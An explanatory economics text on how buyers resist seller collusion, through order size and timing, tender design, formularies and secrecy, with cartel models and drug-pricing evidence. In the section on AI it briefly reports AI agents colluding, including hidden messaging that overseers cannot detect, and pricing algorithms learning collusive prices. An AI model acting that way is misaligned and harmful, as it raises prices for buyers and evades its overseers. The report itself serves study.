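# Buyer power and procurement design as defences against seller collusion

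## How do sellers sustain collusion, and where can a buyer intervene?

Collusion is coordination among sellers that keeps prices or other terms worse for buyers than competition would. The most familiar form is the cartel, whose members secretly agree on prices and pay fines if a competition authority catches them. Buyers also have defences that don't depend on an authority detecting the collusion. They decide how much to order and when, whom to invite to bid and what to reveal afterwards, and these decisions affect how much a seller gains by departing from the collusive terms. Economists discuss these defences as buyer power, which is a buyer's ability to obtain better terms than other buyers get or than sellers would choose to give, and procurement design, which covers the rules by which an organisation buys.

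Collusion is explicit when sellers agree to it, and tacit when, without an agreement, each keeps its price high only because it expects the others to answer a price cut with their own. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, point out that tacit collusion requires no communication, although the resulting prices may closely resemble a cartel's. May and Lee (2022), in *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels*, observe that tacit collusion is less likely than explicit collusion to break competition law. A buyer facing tacit collusion may therefore have no legal complaint, and changing how it buys may be its only remedy.

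### Bid rigging

Many large buyers purchase by tender, which means they describe what they need, invite bids and choose among them. Bid rigging is collusion in a tender, where the bidders agree in advance who will win and what the others will bid. In its updated procurement guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025) defines bid rigging as a conspiracy, among companies that should be competing, to raise the price or lower the quality of what a buyer acquires through bidding.

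Suppose three paving firms could each resurface a road for 80, and they agree that firm A will win the town's contract at 100. B and C can make the tender look competitive by submitting cover bids, which are either higher than A's, such as 106 and 110, or include terms they know the town cannot accept. If B and C stay out of the tender or withdraw their bids, they are practising bid suppression. In bid rotation, the firms take turns winning, so A wins this road, B the next and C the one after. In market division, which the OECD calls market allocation, the firms divide up customers, districts or types of work and don't compete for each other's share. Colluding firms can combine these methods, for example by using cover bids to disguise a rotation.

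Firms that lose on purpose often receive something in return. The OECD mentions subcontracts from the winner, cash, and payments on invoices for work that nobody did. This compensation shares out the profits of collusion and also helps to stop the losers from cheating.

### The basic condition

To coordinate, sellers typically need a common understanding, a way to monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and a credible punishment for anyone who does not, according to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), which draws on work by the economist George Stigler. The simplest model assumes the understanding and the monitoring are in place, so whether collusion lasts depends on whether the punishment outweighs the temptation to cheat.

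Suppose N sellers make the same product at the same unit cost. Competition would push the price down to cost and leave them no profit, but by colluding they share a total profit of π in each period, or π/N each. A seller that undercuts the collusive price slightly wins the whole order and earns almost all of π for one period. The others respond by cutting their prices to cost from the next period onwards, and no seller earns a profit again.

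Profit in the future counts for less than profit today. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit of profit received next period, and the closer it is to 1, the more a seller cares about the future. A seller that keeps to the collusive price therefore expects

π/N + δπ/N + δ²π/N + … = (π/N) × 1/(1 − δ).

Undercutting brings π. Collusion holds if the stream is worth at least as much as the single gain:

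(π/N) × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which rearranges to **δ ≥ 1 − 1/N**.

Here 1/N is the share of the business a seller already has, and 1 − 1/N is the share it could take by undercutting the others. The larger this second share is, the more patient a seller must be to keep colluding.

When three sellers split a profit of 90 per period, each receives 30. If the discount factor δ is 0.6, the stream of 30s is worth 30/0.4 = 75. That is less than the 90 a seller could take by undercutting once, so every seller would rather undercut. If δ is 0.7, the stream is worth 100 and collusion holds. The threshold is 0.67. Five sellers would receive only 18 each, which raises the threshold to 0.80. At a δ of 0.7, their stream would be worth 60, so collusion would collapse.

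If δ depends only on the per-period interest rate R, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and the condition becomes an upper limit on R.

| Sellers (N) | Each seller's share of 90 | Lowest δ at which collusion holds | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 18 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 11 | 8.2 | 0.91 | 10% |

On these figures, eleven firms that set prices once a year could collude at an interest rate of 10 per cent. That seems too easy, probably because the model leaves out so much. Larger groups have trouble settling on a price without talking, price cuts can go unnoticed, and high prices attract new competitors. Ivaldi and colleagues also stress that theory identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain but is little help in predicting which one they will reach. The threshold is more useful for judging the direction of a change, since anything that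 raises it makes collusion more fragile.

The profit π cancels out of the condition, so a buyer that purchases 10 per cent less from every seller in every period reduces what they earn from colluding but does not make collusion harder to sustain. To break collusion, a buyer has to change the gain from undercutting now relative to the loss that follows.

Rotation without side payments is harder to sustain than an equal split of each period's profit. If three bidders take turns and pay each other nothing, the last in the queue must wait two periods for its first win and three for each win after that. Waiting is worth at least as much to that bidder as undercutting today only if δ²/(1 − δ³) ≥ 1, which requires a discount factor δ of at least about 0.75, compared with 0.67 under an equal split. Subcontracts and cash payments between the sellers bring the arrangement closer to an equal split,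 and so sustain a ring that might otherwise collapse.

### What a buyer can change

Some of the market features that the OECD associates with bid rigging lie largely outside a buyer's control, such as a small number of similar suppliers or high costs of entry. Others are partly the buyer's own doing: steady and predictable demand, frequent tenders for much the same thing, and a strong focus on price. To see how a buyer's choices enter the condition, let C be a seller's profit per period under collusion, D its profit in the period when it undercuts, and P its profit per period during the punishment that follows. Collusion then holds if

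δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Putting in D = π, C = π/N and P = 0 gives back 1 − 1/N.

A buyer can make undercutting more profitable by placing large, infrequent orders, which put more of its business into the order now on offer. It can also unintentionally reduce the reward for undercutting, for example by barring any bidder from winning more than half of a contract, which lowers D.

How much an undercutter loses in punishment depends on P. In the example with three sellers and a profit of 90, the buyer could promise an undercutter a follow-on contract worth 15 per period, whatever the others then charge. The threshold would rise from 0.67 to (90 − 30)/(90 − 15) = 0.80, the same as with five sellers and no promise. Sellers can lower the threshold with harsher punishments. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the European case *Compagnie Maritime Belge*, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting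 ships" to compete head to head with the vessels of one targeted rival.

Sellers can punish a price cut only if they detect it. A seller that sees only its own sales cannot be sure whether it lost an order because a rival undercut it or because the customer bought nothing. Ivaldi and colleagues model this with two sellers and demand that vanishes in any period with probability μ. Even if every lost sale sets off an endless price war, collusion requires a discount factor δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − μ)). The threshold is the usual 0.50 at μ = 0 and about 0.63 at μ = 0.2. Once μ exceeds one half, collusion fails however patient the sellers are. A buyer can add to sellers' uncertainty by not disclosing the winning price or the reasons for its decision.

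N is the number of independent sellers, so two bidders with the same owner, or with one person setting both prices, count as one. A newcomer can make collusion harder to sustain without staying permanently. If two incumbents expect an outsider to turn up with probability μ in each future period and sell at cost, the threshold becomes 1/(2 − μ). When μ is 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.67, the same as with a permanent third seller.

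A buyer's outside option is what it can do if it rejects every current offer, such as waiting, making the product itself or sponsoring a new supplier. If sellers with a cost of 60 charge 100, and the buyer could make the product itself for 80, the sellers can then charge no more than 80, which halves their margin. But they can collude as easily at 80 as at 100, because profit cancels out of the condition for sustaining collusion. The option threatens the collusion itself when sellers believe that the buyer may use it and take future orders away, which has the same effect on them as the visiting outsider.

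### Buyer power and monopsony

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith used the term "countervailing power" for buyer power that arises in response to sellers' market power and offsets it. European merger guidelines use a similar idea. Their summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, defines countervailing buyer power as bargaining strength that comes from the buyer's size, its commercial significance to the seller and its ability to switch suppliers.

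Monopsony, which people often confuse with countervailing power, is a buyer's power to lower the price by buying less from sellers who have little power of their own. For example, a valley's only dairy might be able to resell every tanker of milk for 50. The farmers produce the first tankers at a cost of about 10, and each further tanker costs 1 more. Competing dairies would bid the price up to 50 and buy 40 tankers. A single dairy earns most by buying only 20 tankers at 30 each, for a profit of 400. The farmers then don't produce the other 20 tankers, which would have been worth more than they cost. This works only if supply becomes more expensive as it grows, which is why May and Lee expect monopsony mainly in agriculture, natural resources and labour markets.

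A hospital group facing two drug makers that charge 50 for a drug that costs them 20 can obtain a price of 35 by threatening to move its order. It then buys as much as before, and possibly more. May and Lee distinguish this bargaining power from monopsony, in which the buyer actually cuts its purchases rather than only threatening to. They note that a strong buyer can still push risks onto its suppliers or leave them too little profit to innovate, which may eventually harm its own customers. But when sellers are colluding, the buyer is bargaining over a margin that competition would have removed anyway.

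### Buyers and sellers that use AI

The principal, such as a town or a company, pays for a purchase but often has a purchasing officer choose the supplier. The officer's interests can differ from the principal's, and the OECD warns of corrupt insiders who help a bidding ring in return for a reward.

An AI provider is a firm that sells access to AI models or to the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An AI selling agent sets prices or bids for a seller. An AI buying agent searches, negotiates or purchases for a buyer. Developers build such agents and services on a trained AI model, called a base model. Several competing sellers may use the same base model, in which case counting company names may overstate the number of independent sellers. AI safety researchers use the word collusion more broadly than economists do. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms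 to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) apply it to any undesired cooperation among AI agents, including the exchange of messages that an overseer cannot detect. Buyers have reason to worry mainly about collusion that raises prices, which pricing algorithms have already learned in simulations.

AI services raise the question now because businesses are coming to depend on them while a small number of firms supply the best models. Prices so far suggest that these firms are competing. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026), the number of developers offering the best available quality for a given price rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and the quality-adjusted price of language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Under the basic condition, however, eight identical sellers could still sustain collusion at any interest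 rate below about 14 per cent per pricing period. Rapid innovation is probably a better protection against collusion than the number of sellers, since a developer stays at the frontier for only a few months and cannot count on a share of future profits. The OECD nevertheless describes the market as highly oligopolistic and expects the structural risks to competition to intensify. These risks include the bundling of AI with other products, which makes it harder for customers to leave. AI agents could make collusion easier or harder. Pricing software can detect and respond to a rival's published price within minutes, which shortens the time in which undercutting is profitable. But the OECD suggests that AI buying agents might negotiate with each seller separately, making it harder for sellers to observe one another's offers.

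## Do large buyers pay less, and does their power come from size or from choice?

In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that strong buyers now restrained powerful sellers in many industries where a few large firms had stopped competing on price. Economists had looked for that restraint only among sellers, expecting a firm that overcharged to lose its customers to another seller. In his chapter on countervailing power, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), he also argued that power on one side of a market tends to produce power on the other, because a seller's market power gives its customers a reason to organise, both to protect themselves and to capture part of its profits.

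Galbraith's main example of a powerful buyer was the large retail chain. A chain could make a product itself, or give one manufacturer all its business in return for a lower price. More often it left the manufacturer unsure whether the next order would come. These tactics need a buyer whose orders matter to the seller and who can go elsewhere, and Galbraith did not try to separate these two conditions.

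Galbraith saw limits to his theory. When demand exceeds supply, as during inflation, a seller has other customers waiting and no reason to give way to any one buyer. Some industries also never develop strong buyers. House builders in the United States, for example, were small and bought materials in small quantities from powerful suppliers, so he doubted that ending collusion among the builders would make houses much cheaper.

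Criticism soon followed in Simon Whitney's *Errors in the Concept of Countervailing Power* (1953) and George Stigler's *The Economist Plays with Blocs* (1954). Economists associate Stigler with the objection that concentrated buyers and sellers may share the gain at consumers' expense. Snyder (2008), in the dictionary entry *Countervailing Power*, describes the concept as still controversial, partly because economists have no standard model of bargaining between two powerful sides.

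A large buyer can win a discount without lowering the price consumers pay. Suppose a manufacturer makes a product for 20, and consumers buy 100 − p units at a retail price of p. If many shops compete and have no other costs, the manufacturer does best by charging them 60. They resell at 60, consumers buy 40 units, and the manufacturer earns 1,600. If one chain then replaces all the shops, it may bargain the wholesale price down by a third, to 40. A retail price of 60 still maximises the two firms' combined profit, at 1,600, so they have every reason to keep that price and trade 40 units. Each firm then earns 800.

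Whether large buyers win discounts at all is a separate matter, and easier to test.

### Antibiotic prices in the United States

Ellison and Snyder (2010), in *Countervailing Power in Wholesale Pharmaceuticals*, asked whether a large buyer pays less even when it faces a monopolist, or only when sellers compete. Their data covered almost every prescription antibiotic sold in the United States from January 1992 to August 1996, with 132 drugs and 189 manufacturers. They used the prices that buyers and manufacturers had negotiated, not list prices.

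They mainly compared the prices that chains (four or more drugstores) and independents (three or fewer) paid for the same manufacturer's drug, in the same dose and packaging, in the same month. Drugstores of any size must largely fill prescriptions as doctors write them, so chains and independents have about the same ability to switch between drugs. A difference in price should therefore reflect size.

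A drugstore's ability to switch suppliers depends on the drug. While a patent lasts, a drugstore that refuses to stock the drug loses the sale, so the manufacturer is in effect a monopolist. Once a generic version appears, some states let the pharmacist choose between it and the brand. When several firms make the generic, the pharmacist can choose freely among them.

Ellison and Snyder then compared drugstores with hospitals and with health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that also organise their members' care. Hospitals and HMOs can tell their doctors which drugs to prescribe. The table gives the discounts as ordinary percentages, but the study reports differences in logarithms as percentages, so its largest discount is 33 per cent instead of 28.

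| Type of antibiotic | Chains, compared with independents | Hospitals, compared with all drugstores | HMOs, compared with all drugstores |
|---|---|---|---|
| On patent | none | 7% | 8% |
| Branded, with generic rivals | 0.3% | 28% | 19% |
| Generic, one maker | 1.7% | 14% | 11% |
| Generic, several makers | 0.3% (not significant) | 13% | 4% |

On a 50-dollar pack, the largest discount is 14 dollars for hospitals and 85 cents for chains, and the chains' discount is only weakly statistically significant. Chains got no measurable discount from patent holders. This also counts against the idea that large buyers pay less because they are cheaper to serve, since a monopolist would presumably pass on some of that saving too. Chains got almost no discount where several firms made the same generic. Ellison and Snyder suggest that competition had already brought those prices close to cost, which fits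 Galbraith's remark that a buyer can only take away profits that a supplier has.

The evidence is against size as the reason hospitals pay less than drugstores, although the data do not record how large each buyer is. When Ellison and Snyder wrote, the largest drugstore chain had over 6,200 shops and the largest hospital chain had about 170 hospitals. Yet hospitals paid about 25 per cent less than chain drugstores for branded drugs with generic rivals. The true discounts were probably larger, because manufacturers also gave some hospitals and HMOs secret rebates that are not in the data.

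Hospitals paid 13 per cent less than drugstores for generics with several makers, although drugstores can choose among those makers just as freely. This result fits less well with the argument that buyer power comes from choice. Drugstores may hesitate to switch because regular customers dislike it when their pills change shape or colour, but Ellison and Snyder doubt that this explains the whole gap.

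### How a formulary makes sellers compete

Hospitals limit their doctors' choice with a restrictive formulary, a list of the drugs they may prescribe. Suppose firms A and B hold patents on two equally good drugs, which each cost 20 to make and sell for 100. A drugstore chain fills 10,000 prescriptions a year, half of them for each drug. If the chain asks A for a price of 90, A can safely refuse. Agreeing would lose it 10 on each of its 5,000 prescriptions and win it none of B's, because doctors, not the chain, choose the drug. If the chain were ten times as large, A would lose ten times as much by agreeing.

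A hospital with only 1,000 patients is in a better position if it is willing to list just one of the drugs. If the two firms split its patients equally, A earns 500 × 80 = 40,000. By supplying all 1,000 patients at a price of 90, A could earn 70,000, and any price above 60 would earn it more than sharing. B has the same incentive, so if the two firms really compete, the price falls towards 20.

A and B can still collude when a hospital uses a formulary. Each is a monopolist when selling to drugstores, because neither can take the other's prescriptions, so they have no need to collude there. But hospitals are willing to choose between them, so the basic condition for two sellers applies, and collusion holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.5.

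Drug makers recognised the distinction between size and choice. When a group of drugstores sued them over the discounts they gave to HMOs, some of the manufacturers settled by paying 350 million dollars and promising to offer the same discounts to any retailer that could affect a drug's market share. Ellison and Snyder point out that this promise did little more than restate the manufacturers' existing reason for giving discounts.

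A formulary gives patients and doctors less choice of drugs. Earlier studies reviewed by Ellison and Snyder found that restrictive formularies reduced spending on drugs but not on health care overall, because other treatment replaced the excluded drugs.

### Other markets

*Insurer‐hospital bargaining* (Sorensen, 2003) studied the discounts that Connecticut hospitals gave to insurers and other payers between 1995 and 1998, after the state had deregulated hospital prices. Larger payers obtained slightly better terms, while payers that could channel patients towards cheaper hospitals obtained much larger discounts. Ellison and Snyder note that Sorensen found no significant interaction between size and the ability to switch, so Snyder's dictionary entry overstates the result when it cites the study as evidence that size brings discounts only where suppliers compete.

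Ellison and Snyder also cite a British groceries inquiry in which the Competition Commission compared the prices retailers paid their suppliers. Large retailers paid significantly less for own-label goods, which many manufacturers could make for them, but not for manufacturers' brands. This resembles the antibiotic result, though the industries are very different.

Cable television is harder to reconcile with the antibiotic evidence. *Size Effects and Bargaining Power in the Multichannel Television Industry* (Doudchenko and Yurukoglu, 2016) estimates that large distributors such as Comcast pay about 25 per cent less for content than smaller ones. Popular channels have few close substitutes, so the antibiotic evidence implies that size should have earned very little discount. The estimate depends on the assumptions of a model of the negotiations, but the industries also differ. A drugstore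 that won't stock a patented drug loses the sale, whereas a distributor that drops one channel can keep many of its subscribers while the channel loses a large part of its audience. Size may bring a larger discount when the buyer can credibly do without the product.

### When a larger buyer pays more

Economists give several reasons why a large buyer might pay less. It may be cheaper to supply, or better able to make the product itself, as in a model by Michael Katz. Its orders may be harder for the seller to replace. In Snyder's models of repeated competition, colluding sellers have to charge a large buyer less to keep one another from undercutting.

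With a single seller, size can strengthen or weaken a buyer's bargaining position. Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, studied mergers between buyers, using cable television as their case. In their model, a merger strengthens the buyers if each further unit sold adds less to the seller's surplus than the one before (a concave function), and weakens them if it adds more (a convex one).

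Whether a large buyer pays less can depend on the seller's costs. Suppose four shops each want one unit that is worth 100 to them, and each splits the gain from its own purchase equally with the seller, assuming the other three sales will go ahead. If the four units cost 10, 20, 30 and 40 to make, every shop bargains as though it were buying the last unit, which costs 40. The gain is 60, so each shop pays 40 + 30 = 70. If two of the shops merge, they bargain together over the last two units, which cost 70 to make and are worth 200. The gain is 130, so they pay 70 + 65 = 135, or 67.50 per unit.

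If the costs are reversed, so that the first unit costs 40 and the last only 10, a single shop pays 10 + 45 = 55. The merged shops bargain over two units that cost 30 in total, and they pay 30 + 85 = 115, or 57.50 each. Merging makes them worse off because they can no longer bargain as if each shop were buying the cheap last unit. If every unit costs the same, size makes no difference. Snyder's entry also mentions a 2007 laboratory experiment in which large buyers got discounts only when the surplus had a particular curvature, as the theory predicts.

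These models matter for collusion because sellers that coordinate perfectly bargain like one monopolist. A buyer facing such a group cannot rely on its own size alone to lower the price, and may do better to try to get one member to break the agreement.

### Large orders and large buyers

Buyer size is distinct from order size, because a small buyer can place a large order and a large buyer can split its purchases into many small ones. Linde, Norton and Siebert (2019), in *The Effect of Bargaining Power Determinants on Pharmaceutical Prices*, could separate the two because Brazil records individual drug purchases by public buyers, most of them municipalities. They examined 20 generic drugs for high blood pressure and heart disease in 2015 and 2016. They used prices and estimates of demand to work out how each buyer and seller divided the gains from a sale, and found that buyers received 55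 per cent on average.

Orders that were 10 per cent larger had prices about 6 per cent lower. For orders of the same size, municipalities with 10 per cent more inhabitants paid only about half a per cent less. Buyers also got lower prices when they bought several drugs from the same seller. Municipalities that bought the same drug more often within a month tended to pay more, perhaps because they had misjudged how much they would need and were short of time.

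These figures probably overstate what a buyer could save by ordering more, since a municipality that gets a good price may buy more because of it. Linde and colleagues also did not study collusion, which they mention only in a footnote about American states' lawsuits against generic drug makers. Their model assumes that each price comes from a separate negotiation between one buyer and one seller. If some sellers had colluded, this would have appeared in the estimates as strong bargaining by sellers, with no way to identify the cause from the method.

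### Who benefits from the discount?

In the earlier example, the chain kept its whole discount because it had no competitors. If several competing shops get the wholesale price of 40, they have to resell at 40, and consumers buy 60 units instead of 40. Whether a discount reaches consumers therefore depends on how much the buyers compete when they resell.

Economists who have modelled this disagree about how often it happens. In some of the models Snyder reviews, more countervailing power leads to higher consumer prices. *Countervailing Power* (Alexander, 2020) cites work by Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti on mergers between intermediaries, the firms that stand between producers and consumers. The paper was written for the American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit advocacy organisation. Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti concluded that such a merger lowers consumer prices only if suppliers face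 little competition, intermediaries face a lot, and the merging firms are not close competitors, conditions they said few markets meet. Alexander also cites studies of American health insurance. Several link greater concentration among insurers to lower hospital prices, but other research found that patients' premiums still rose.

More competition between insurers can either lower or raise the prices they pay hospitals. Ho and Lee (2013), in *Insurer Competition and Negotiated Hospital Prices*, explain that it can hold premiums down, which leaves less for hospitals to bargain over, but can also help a hospital negotiate higher prices by playing insurers against each other. The competition that makes buyers pass on a discount may therefore also make the discount harder to obtain.

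A large buyer's discount may also raise the prices that small buyers pay. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. The increase needs explaining, since the seller could have charged small buyers more before the discount. One explanation is that the large retailer cuts its prices and takes customers from small retailers, whose orders shrink, leaving them in a weaker bargaining position.

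Galbraith expected nearly the opposite. He thought a seller would have to give smaller buyers part of the discount too or depend even more on its largest customers. Comparing large and small buyers' prices cannot settle the matter alone. If everyone pays 50 at first, and later the chain pays 45 and the independents pay 52, the chain appears to get a 13 per cent discount. It has saved 10 per cent, and the rest of the gap comes from the independents' price increase. Ellison and Snyder's figures are differences of this kind. However, the gap between chains and independents was so small that any waterbed effect between them must have been slight, unless it raised or lowered both prices together.

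### Countervailing power as policy

Alexander argues mainly against the proposal that competition law should let firms merge or bargain together because they face a powerful firm on the other side. Businesses as different as Apple and Uber's drivers have put forward versions of it. Like Stigler, she objects that two monopolists at neighbouring stages of a supply chain will soon see that they both gain from a high consumer price. She adds that American antitrust law does not forbid this, because they can reach that price without any agreement. Allowing buyers to combine would therefore create a second monopoly without removing the first.

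Kirkwood (2012) had earlier taken a more favourable view in *Powerful Buyers and Merger Enforcement*, although he was a senior fellow of the same institute. He argues that buyers such as Walmart and Costco often play strong suppliers against one another and that consumers frequently benefit. In the models he cites, a single strong buyer facing a monopolist usually buys more than a group of competing buyers would, and consumer prices fall, provided the buyer has no monopoly over its own customers. He also describes how one discount can undo a pricing arrangement when other buyers hear of it and demand the same, the concession spreads from seller to seller, and a price war eventually breaks out. He wants the authorities to block buyer mergers in ten situations where he expects harm, including those with a waterbed effect, but not to treat all countervailing power as suspect.

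The two positions are similar in that both depend on whether the buyer faces competition when it resells. Kirkwood's is more useful for markets where sellers collude, because it allows for the possibility that a discount will spread and break up the collusion. But the antibiotic evidence gives little support to a merger that makes a buyer larger without making it more able to switch, and Ellison and Snyder conclude from that evidence that large buyers do not make antitrust enforcement unnecessary.

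Much of the argument about consumers does not apply when the buyer is the final user. Alexander accepts that a strong buyer can help consumers if the buyer is a group of consumers acting together or the federal government acting for them. Similarly, a town that pays less to resurface its roads has no customers to overcharge and keeps the saving in its budget.

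## Why does a large or infrequent order tempt a seller to undercut?

In 1955 and 1956, the five American makers of the antibiotic tetracycline kept quoting the Veterans Administration the same price, $19.1884 per 100-capsule bottle, on orders of up to 30,000 bottles. In October 1956, a military purchasing agency bought the drug for the first time and asked for 94,000 bottles. Two firms bid the usual price, but Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00. In *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, Snyder (1996) quotes this account from Scherer and Ross's 1990 industrial economics textbook as an example of how a large buyer can weaken collusion.

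Lederle's bid was 43 per cent below the usual price, a difference of about 770,000 dollars on the whole order. Prices that match to four decimal places look like collusion, and Time's *Dissent on Wonder Drugs* reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition authority, later accused six companies of rigging the price of tetracycline. The size of the order may not fully explain the low bid, because the military agency was also a new customer, with which the firms had no established pattern of bidding.

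### How large does an order have to be?

Suppose that one ordinary order arrives each period and earns N colluding sellers a combined profit of π. Today's order is S times as large, and everyone expects ordinary orders from the next period onwards. A seller that keeps to the collusive price receives its share of today's profit, Sπ/N, plus its share of later profits, which is worth (π/N) × δ/(1 − δ) today. A seller that undercuts earns almost Sπ now and nothing afterwards. The monopoly price therefore survives only if

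**S ≤ δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)]**.

When S is 1, this reduces to the basic condition. With four sellers and a discount factor δ of 0.9, the limit on S is 9/3 = 3. If an ordinary order earns 100, a seller that undercuts on an order four times as large earns 400. Keeping to the collusive price would earn it 100 today and later profits worth 225, a total of 325, so it does better to undercut.

The 94,000-bottle tetracycline order was about 3.1 times the size of the Veterans Administration's largest order. If every earlier order had been as large as the Veterans Administration's largest, five sellers would have needed a discount factor of about 0.93 to resist undercutting on the tetracycline order, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary one. Most earlier orders were presumably smaller, so the temptation to undercut was probably even greater.

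Sellers can respond to an order above the limit by lowering their price together. Their combined profit on today's order cannot exceed the present value of all their future profits divided by N − 1, which is 900/3 = 300 in the example with four sellers. An order six times the ordinary size would earn them 600 at the monopoly price, so they have to halve their margin. If the order is larger still, their total profit stays at 300 and the buyer gets the benefit.

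### From booms to large buyers

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) develops this argument for industries whose demand rises and falls. The gain from undercutting depends on demand today, while the punishment depends on average demand in the future. Colluding sellers are therefore most tempted to undercut during a boom, and they may have to set lower prices then than in quieter periods.

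In this model the sellers foresee the temptation and lower their prices together, so nobody undercuts. The tetracycline bids don't fit this well, because two firms kept to the old price while two others undercut it by very different amounts. A simpler variant in the working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), may fit better. In that variant the sellers can choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive one, and they switch from colluding to competing whenever demand is high enough.

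If sellers' costs rise as they produce more, an undercutter may not want to supply everything the market demands, which reduces what it can gain. In one of the working paper's numerical examples, the collusive price falls as demand grows but starts to rise again when demand becomes very high. An order too large for any single seller to fill at a reasonable cost may therefore give sellers less reason to undercut than a somewhat smaller one.

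*Why do larger buyers pay lower prices?* (Snyder, 1998) replaces the boom with the arrival of a large buyer. In its first example, six sellers have no production costs and a discount factor of 0.9, and a different buyer arrives each period. Three quarters of the buyers are small and buy 1 − p units at a price of p. The others are twice the size and buy 2 − p units. A monopolist would charge small buyers 0.50 and large ones 1.00. Colluding sellers can also charge small buyers 0.50, but they can charge a large buyer at most 0.38 without tempting a seller to undercut.

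Price doesn't always fall as buyers get larger. In Snyder's second example, buyers' sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 2. The price rises with size to about 0.67 for a buyer of size 1.33, then falls to about 0.25 for the largest. The smallest buyers pay the least, because even a monopolist could not charge them much. Snyder considers the first example more relevant to retailing, where most purchases come from ordinary shops and a superstore's order is unusually large.

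### Secret discounts

Another reason large buyers might do better against collusion is that sellers can more easily keep a discount to them secret, as George Stigler argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). A seller who wants to gain much business from small buyers has to offer discounts to many of them, and a rival may learn of any of those discounts. If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent for each customer, the chance that a rival discovers at least one discount is 63 per cent for a hundred customers and almost 100 per cent for a thousand. One discount to a large buyer could bring in as much business with far less risk. Stigler therefore predicted that sellers would often keep to the agreed price for small retailers while secretly charging large chains less.

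He also calculated how much business a seller could take from a rival before the rival became suspicious. With two sellers whose customers return 95 per cent of the time, a seller could secretly cut its price and safely raise its sales by about 7 per cent if there were 20 buyers, but by only about 2 per cent if there were 200. With few buyers, a seller can lose a noticeable part of its sales by chance, so it cannot tell as easily whether a rival has cheated.

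These figures concern discounts that rivals don't notice. In Snyder's models everyone learns the winning price, so rivals are certain to punish a seller that undercuts, and a large order must bring in enough profit to make up for that punishment. A large buyer that keeps its prices secret may benefit from both effects.

### Ordering less often

If a buyer orders only once every T periods, a seller who undercuts isn't punished until T periods later, so δ^T replaces δ in the basic condition. Suppose a school buys computers from three sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 per year. The sellers can collude if the school replaces a quarter of its computers every year, because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.667. They can still collude if it buys every three years, since 0.9³ is 0.729. Collusion fails if it replaces all its computers every four years, since 0.9⁴ is only 0.656.

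This calculation assumes the sellers meet only in the school's tenders. If they also compete for other schools' orders every month, the other two can punish an undercutter there almost at once, and the four-year gap matters much less.

Stigler noticed a related advantage for buyers who rarely return. He expected collusion to be severely limited in construction, where the important customers keep changing. A company that builds a new factory may not build another for years, so the winning contractor's rivals cannot compare its price with an earlier contract. Unless the bidding is open, they may be unable to tell whether it undercut them.

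### Letting orders pile up

In Snyder's 1996 model, the buyer chooses when to order. Each period, the buyer has a new use for one unit, worth v. It can fill that need later, but with each period of delay the unit keeps only a fraction θ of its value. If a tenth is lost each period, θ is 0.9. One of Snyder's examples is a car-rental company that may lose business if it puts off replacing its old cars.

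When the buyer finally orders k units, the most recent need is worth v, the one before it θv, and so on. The whole backlog is worth v(1 + θ + … + θ^(k−1)). Sellers with no production costs would like to charge this full amount now, and v per period once the buyer returns to ordinary purchases. Each would receive a share of 1/N. An undercutter could take the payment for the whole backlog but would earn nothing later. Keeping to the collusive price is worthwhile only if

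(1/N) × [v(1 + θ + … + θ^(k−1)) + vδ/(1 − δ)] ≥ v(1 + θ + … + θ^(k−1)),

which simplifies to

**δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (N − 1)(1 + θ + … + θ^(k−1))**.

With three sellers and both δ and θ equal to 0.9, the left side is 9. A backlog of five gives 2 × 4.10 = 8.2 on the right side, so the sellers can still take the buyer's whole gain. A backlog of six gives 2 × 4.69 = 9.4, so one of them would rather undercut.

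The buyer may never need to wait. Suppose each new unit is worth 100 to it and the sellers charge 100. Buying at that price brings it no gain, so it can let nine orders accumulate without loss. The backlog is worth 613 to the buyer, but the sellers cannot charge more than 450 for it (half of their future profits of 900) without tempting one of them to undercut. At 450, the buyer would gain 163.

To prevent this, the sellers must leave the buyer enough profit in ordinary periods to make waiting unattractive. Under Snyder's formula, the highest price they can charge is about 83. The buyer then gains 17 each period, or about 102 in present value over nine periods. It would gain the same amount by waiting, so it buys every period and pays 17 less than the monopoly price. Snyder also finds that two sellers, however patient, cannot take more than about 80 per cent of the gains from trade if the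 buyer loses little enough by delaying.

The threat is much weaker when delay greatly reduces the value of the purchase. If θ is 0.5, even an endless backlog is worth less than 2v, so the buyer cannot break perfect collusion among the three sellers by waiting, however long it waits. A hospital that needs antibiotics this week is in this position, or a worse one. Even with θ at 0.9, a backlog of nine units is worth about a third less than the same units bought on time.

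Buyers that cannot postpone their purchases may be able to bring them forward. Snyder reports similar results, under certain assumptions, when a buyer can store several periods' supply or sign a long-term contract for future deliveries. A hospital that cannot make patients wait for an antibiotic might therefore order a year's stock at once.

### How one buyer's size affects the others

Snyder extends the model to several buyers that don't compete with one another. Undercutting to win one buyer's order now costs a seller its future profits from all of them. A backlog therefore threatens collusion most when it comes from a buyer with a large share of the market. With three sellers and θ at 0.9, the sellers need a discount factor of 0.95 to collude perfectly against a single buyer. They need 0.91 if the largest buyer has half the market, 0.83 if it has a quarter, and 0.67 if it has a tenth,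 which is the same as if no buyer could delay buying.

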